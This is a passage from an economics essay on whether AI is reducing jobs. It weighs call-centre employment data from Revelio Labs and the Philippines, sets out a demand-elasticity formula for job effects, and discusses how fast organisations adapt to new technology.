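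The disagreement with national data on young workers is more serious. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, with a range from a 5.5-point fall to a 1-point rise. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

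### Call centres: falling worldwide, growing in the Philippines

AI's effect on customer support jobs looks easy to forecast from AI capabilities. *Where will call center workers go*, a forum post, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a person and will cost pennies with an AI agent. It argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer", so cheaper calls should mean fewer workers.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no such declines in any earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total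 of 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times.

Both reports can be right. The Philippine figure covers more kinds of work and ends earlier, and employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide. Neither figure measures what employment would have been without AI.

Suppose AI raises the number of calls each worker can handle by a fraction g, and the price of a call falls in proportion. Write ε for the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls 1 percent. Then

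jobs after / jobs before = (1 + g)^(ε − 1)

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in an earlier study that an AI assistant helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. The table compares that gain with a doubling.

| Rise in demand when price falls 1% | Jobs if AI raises calls per hour by 15% | Jobs if AI doubles calls per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13% | −50% |
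| 0.5% | −7% | −29% |
| 1% | No change | No change |
| 2% | +15% | +100% |

Better AI makes the gains and losses larger, but whether jobs are gained or lost depends on the customers. A capability trend contains no information about ε. (The formula covers only AI that helps workers. A call that AI resolves alone needs no worker at any price.)

Data on AI use are not enough for a forecast either. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer support, in which AI resolves 9 percent of support conversations alone and 76 percent involve both AI and people. If the assisted conversations went 15 percent faster, and all conversations were equally long, handling the same number would take 19 percent fewer workers. Employment actually fell 5.3 percent from its peak, less than a third of that. Demand may have grown, the easy conversations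 that AI handles may have been short, or companies may have been slow to cut staff. Employment is probably more than 5.3 percent below where it would otherwise have been, though, because call centres had been growing for more than a decade before the peak.

The support study also found that inexperienced workers gained most from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell relative to that of older workers in exposed occupations, including customer support, even though the gains for beginners might have been expected to lead firms to hire more of them.

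### Separating AI from offshoring and weak demand

Companies have moved support work to cheaper countries for decades, so support jobs could fall in rich countries and grow in the Philippines even if AI had no effect. Customers might also be buying less. Revelio Labs made a useful comparison between call-centre jobs and other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. Call-centre employment followed the other jobs closely before ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing.

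That counts against a general slump in those countries. But CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* reports that about 70 percent of the Philippines' outsourced work comes from North America, so weak demand among American companies would hurt call centres in Manila much more than offices that serve local customers. The companies that buy the service would be a better source of evidence.

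| Evidence | If AI is the main cause | If offshoring is | If weak demand is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customer contacts, including those AI handles | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Contacts that reach a person | Falling | Steady or rising | Falling |
| One company's support staff at home and abroad | Fewer in both | Fewer at home, more abroad | Fewer in both |
| Routine chats compared with difficult phone calls | Jobs in routine chat go first | Jobs that are easy to move go first | Both decline with sales |

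The evidence would be better still if a company introduced a chatbot for some products before others, especially if it chose the order at random. Comparing staffing changes between the early and later products would measure the chatbot's effect, much as rainfall traces out demand in Koopmans' example. Comparing companies that did and didn't adopt AI provides weaker evidence, because falling sales may lead a company to adopt AI to save money.

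AI may also cause offshoring. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. If AI helps a worker in Manila serve customers in Ohio, it could reduce call-centre jobs in America and increase them in the Philippines. AI would then have partly caused the growth in Philippine jobs, and an analysis that treated offshoring as a separate cause would understate AI's effect on American jobs.

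Expected laws also make AI's effects harder to identify. American politicians have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposals to bring such work back to the United States. The economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. A slowdown there could therefore look like the result of automation even if the proposed rules caused it.

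The outsourcing industry's lower jobs forecast is little evidence of a shock from AI, though it could easily be mistaken for such evidence. The industry had aimed for 2.5 million workers across all outsourced services by 2028, which would require growth of 9.6 percent a year from 2025. It cut its best case to 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year. Growth in 2025 was 3.7 percent, so the lower target mostly corrects earlier optimism.

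### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI a transformative technology. But a drug that AI discovers in a week must still go through years of clinical trials. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and ask whether drug testing can be made faster and more efficient.

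*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the historical case by comparing AI with electricity, whose productivity benefits took decades to appear because factories had to reorganise around electric motors. The small rise in software releases fits this pattern, as does some evidence from the Philippines. Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025) cites a World Bank report in which two-thirds of Philippine firms that export digital services were using AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs change.

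Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If that gap persists, trends based on checkable tasks will overstate how much of a real job AI can take over.

This argument also relies on extrapolation, from how long organisations took to adapt to earlier technologies, when people did all of the adapting. If AI can test software, redesign procedures and train staff, it may shorten the delays as well as the original task. This is Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law, applied to organisations. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the earlier essay by oliviahelens, likewise objects that AI may be very different from the technologies it is compared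 with.

Some effects don't have to wait for existing organisations to change. A new company can build its work around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals. An employer can stop recruiting beginners without reorganising anything, and if AI caused even half of the gap in the payroll data, it did so within four years. AI has also been adopted faster than electricity was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers already used generative AI. AI companies can also use new models in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adapt, as the speed-up at Anthropic suggests.

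These objections are strongest for computer work that firms are free to reorganise. They are weaker where the law requires a human decision or a physical trial, or where customers insist on a person. Kapoor and colleagues' view will therefore probably hold for some years in medicine, but it could fail much sooner in software.

The GitHub figures suggest that any large further increase in releases would have to come from speeding up work other than coding. If writing code was originally 19 percent of the work, further improvement in AI's coding can add only about 3 percent to releases. If AI also halved the time for everything else, releases would rise to 2.3 times their original level. The timing depends on when companies trust AI to test and approve software, which forecasters can't predict by extrapolating AI's coding ability.
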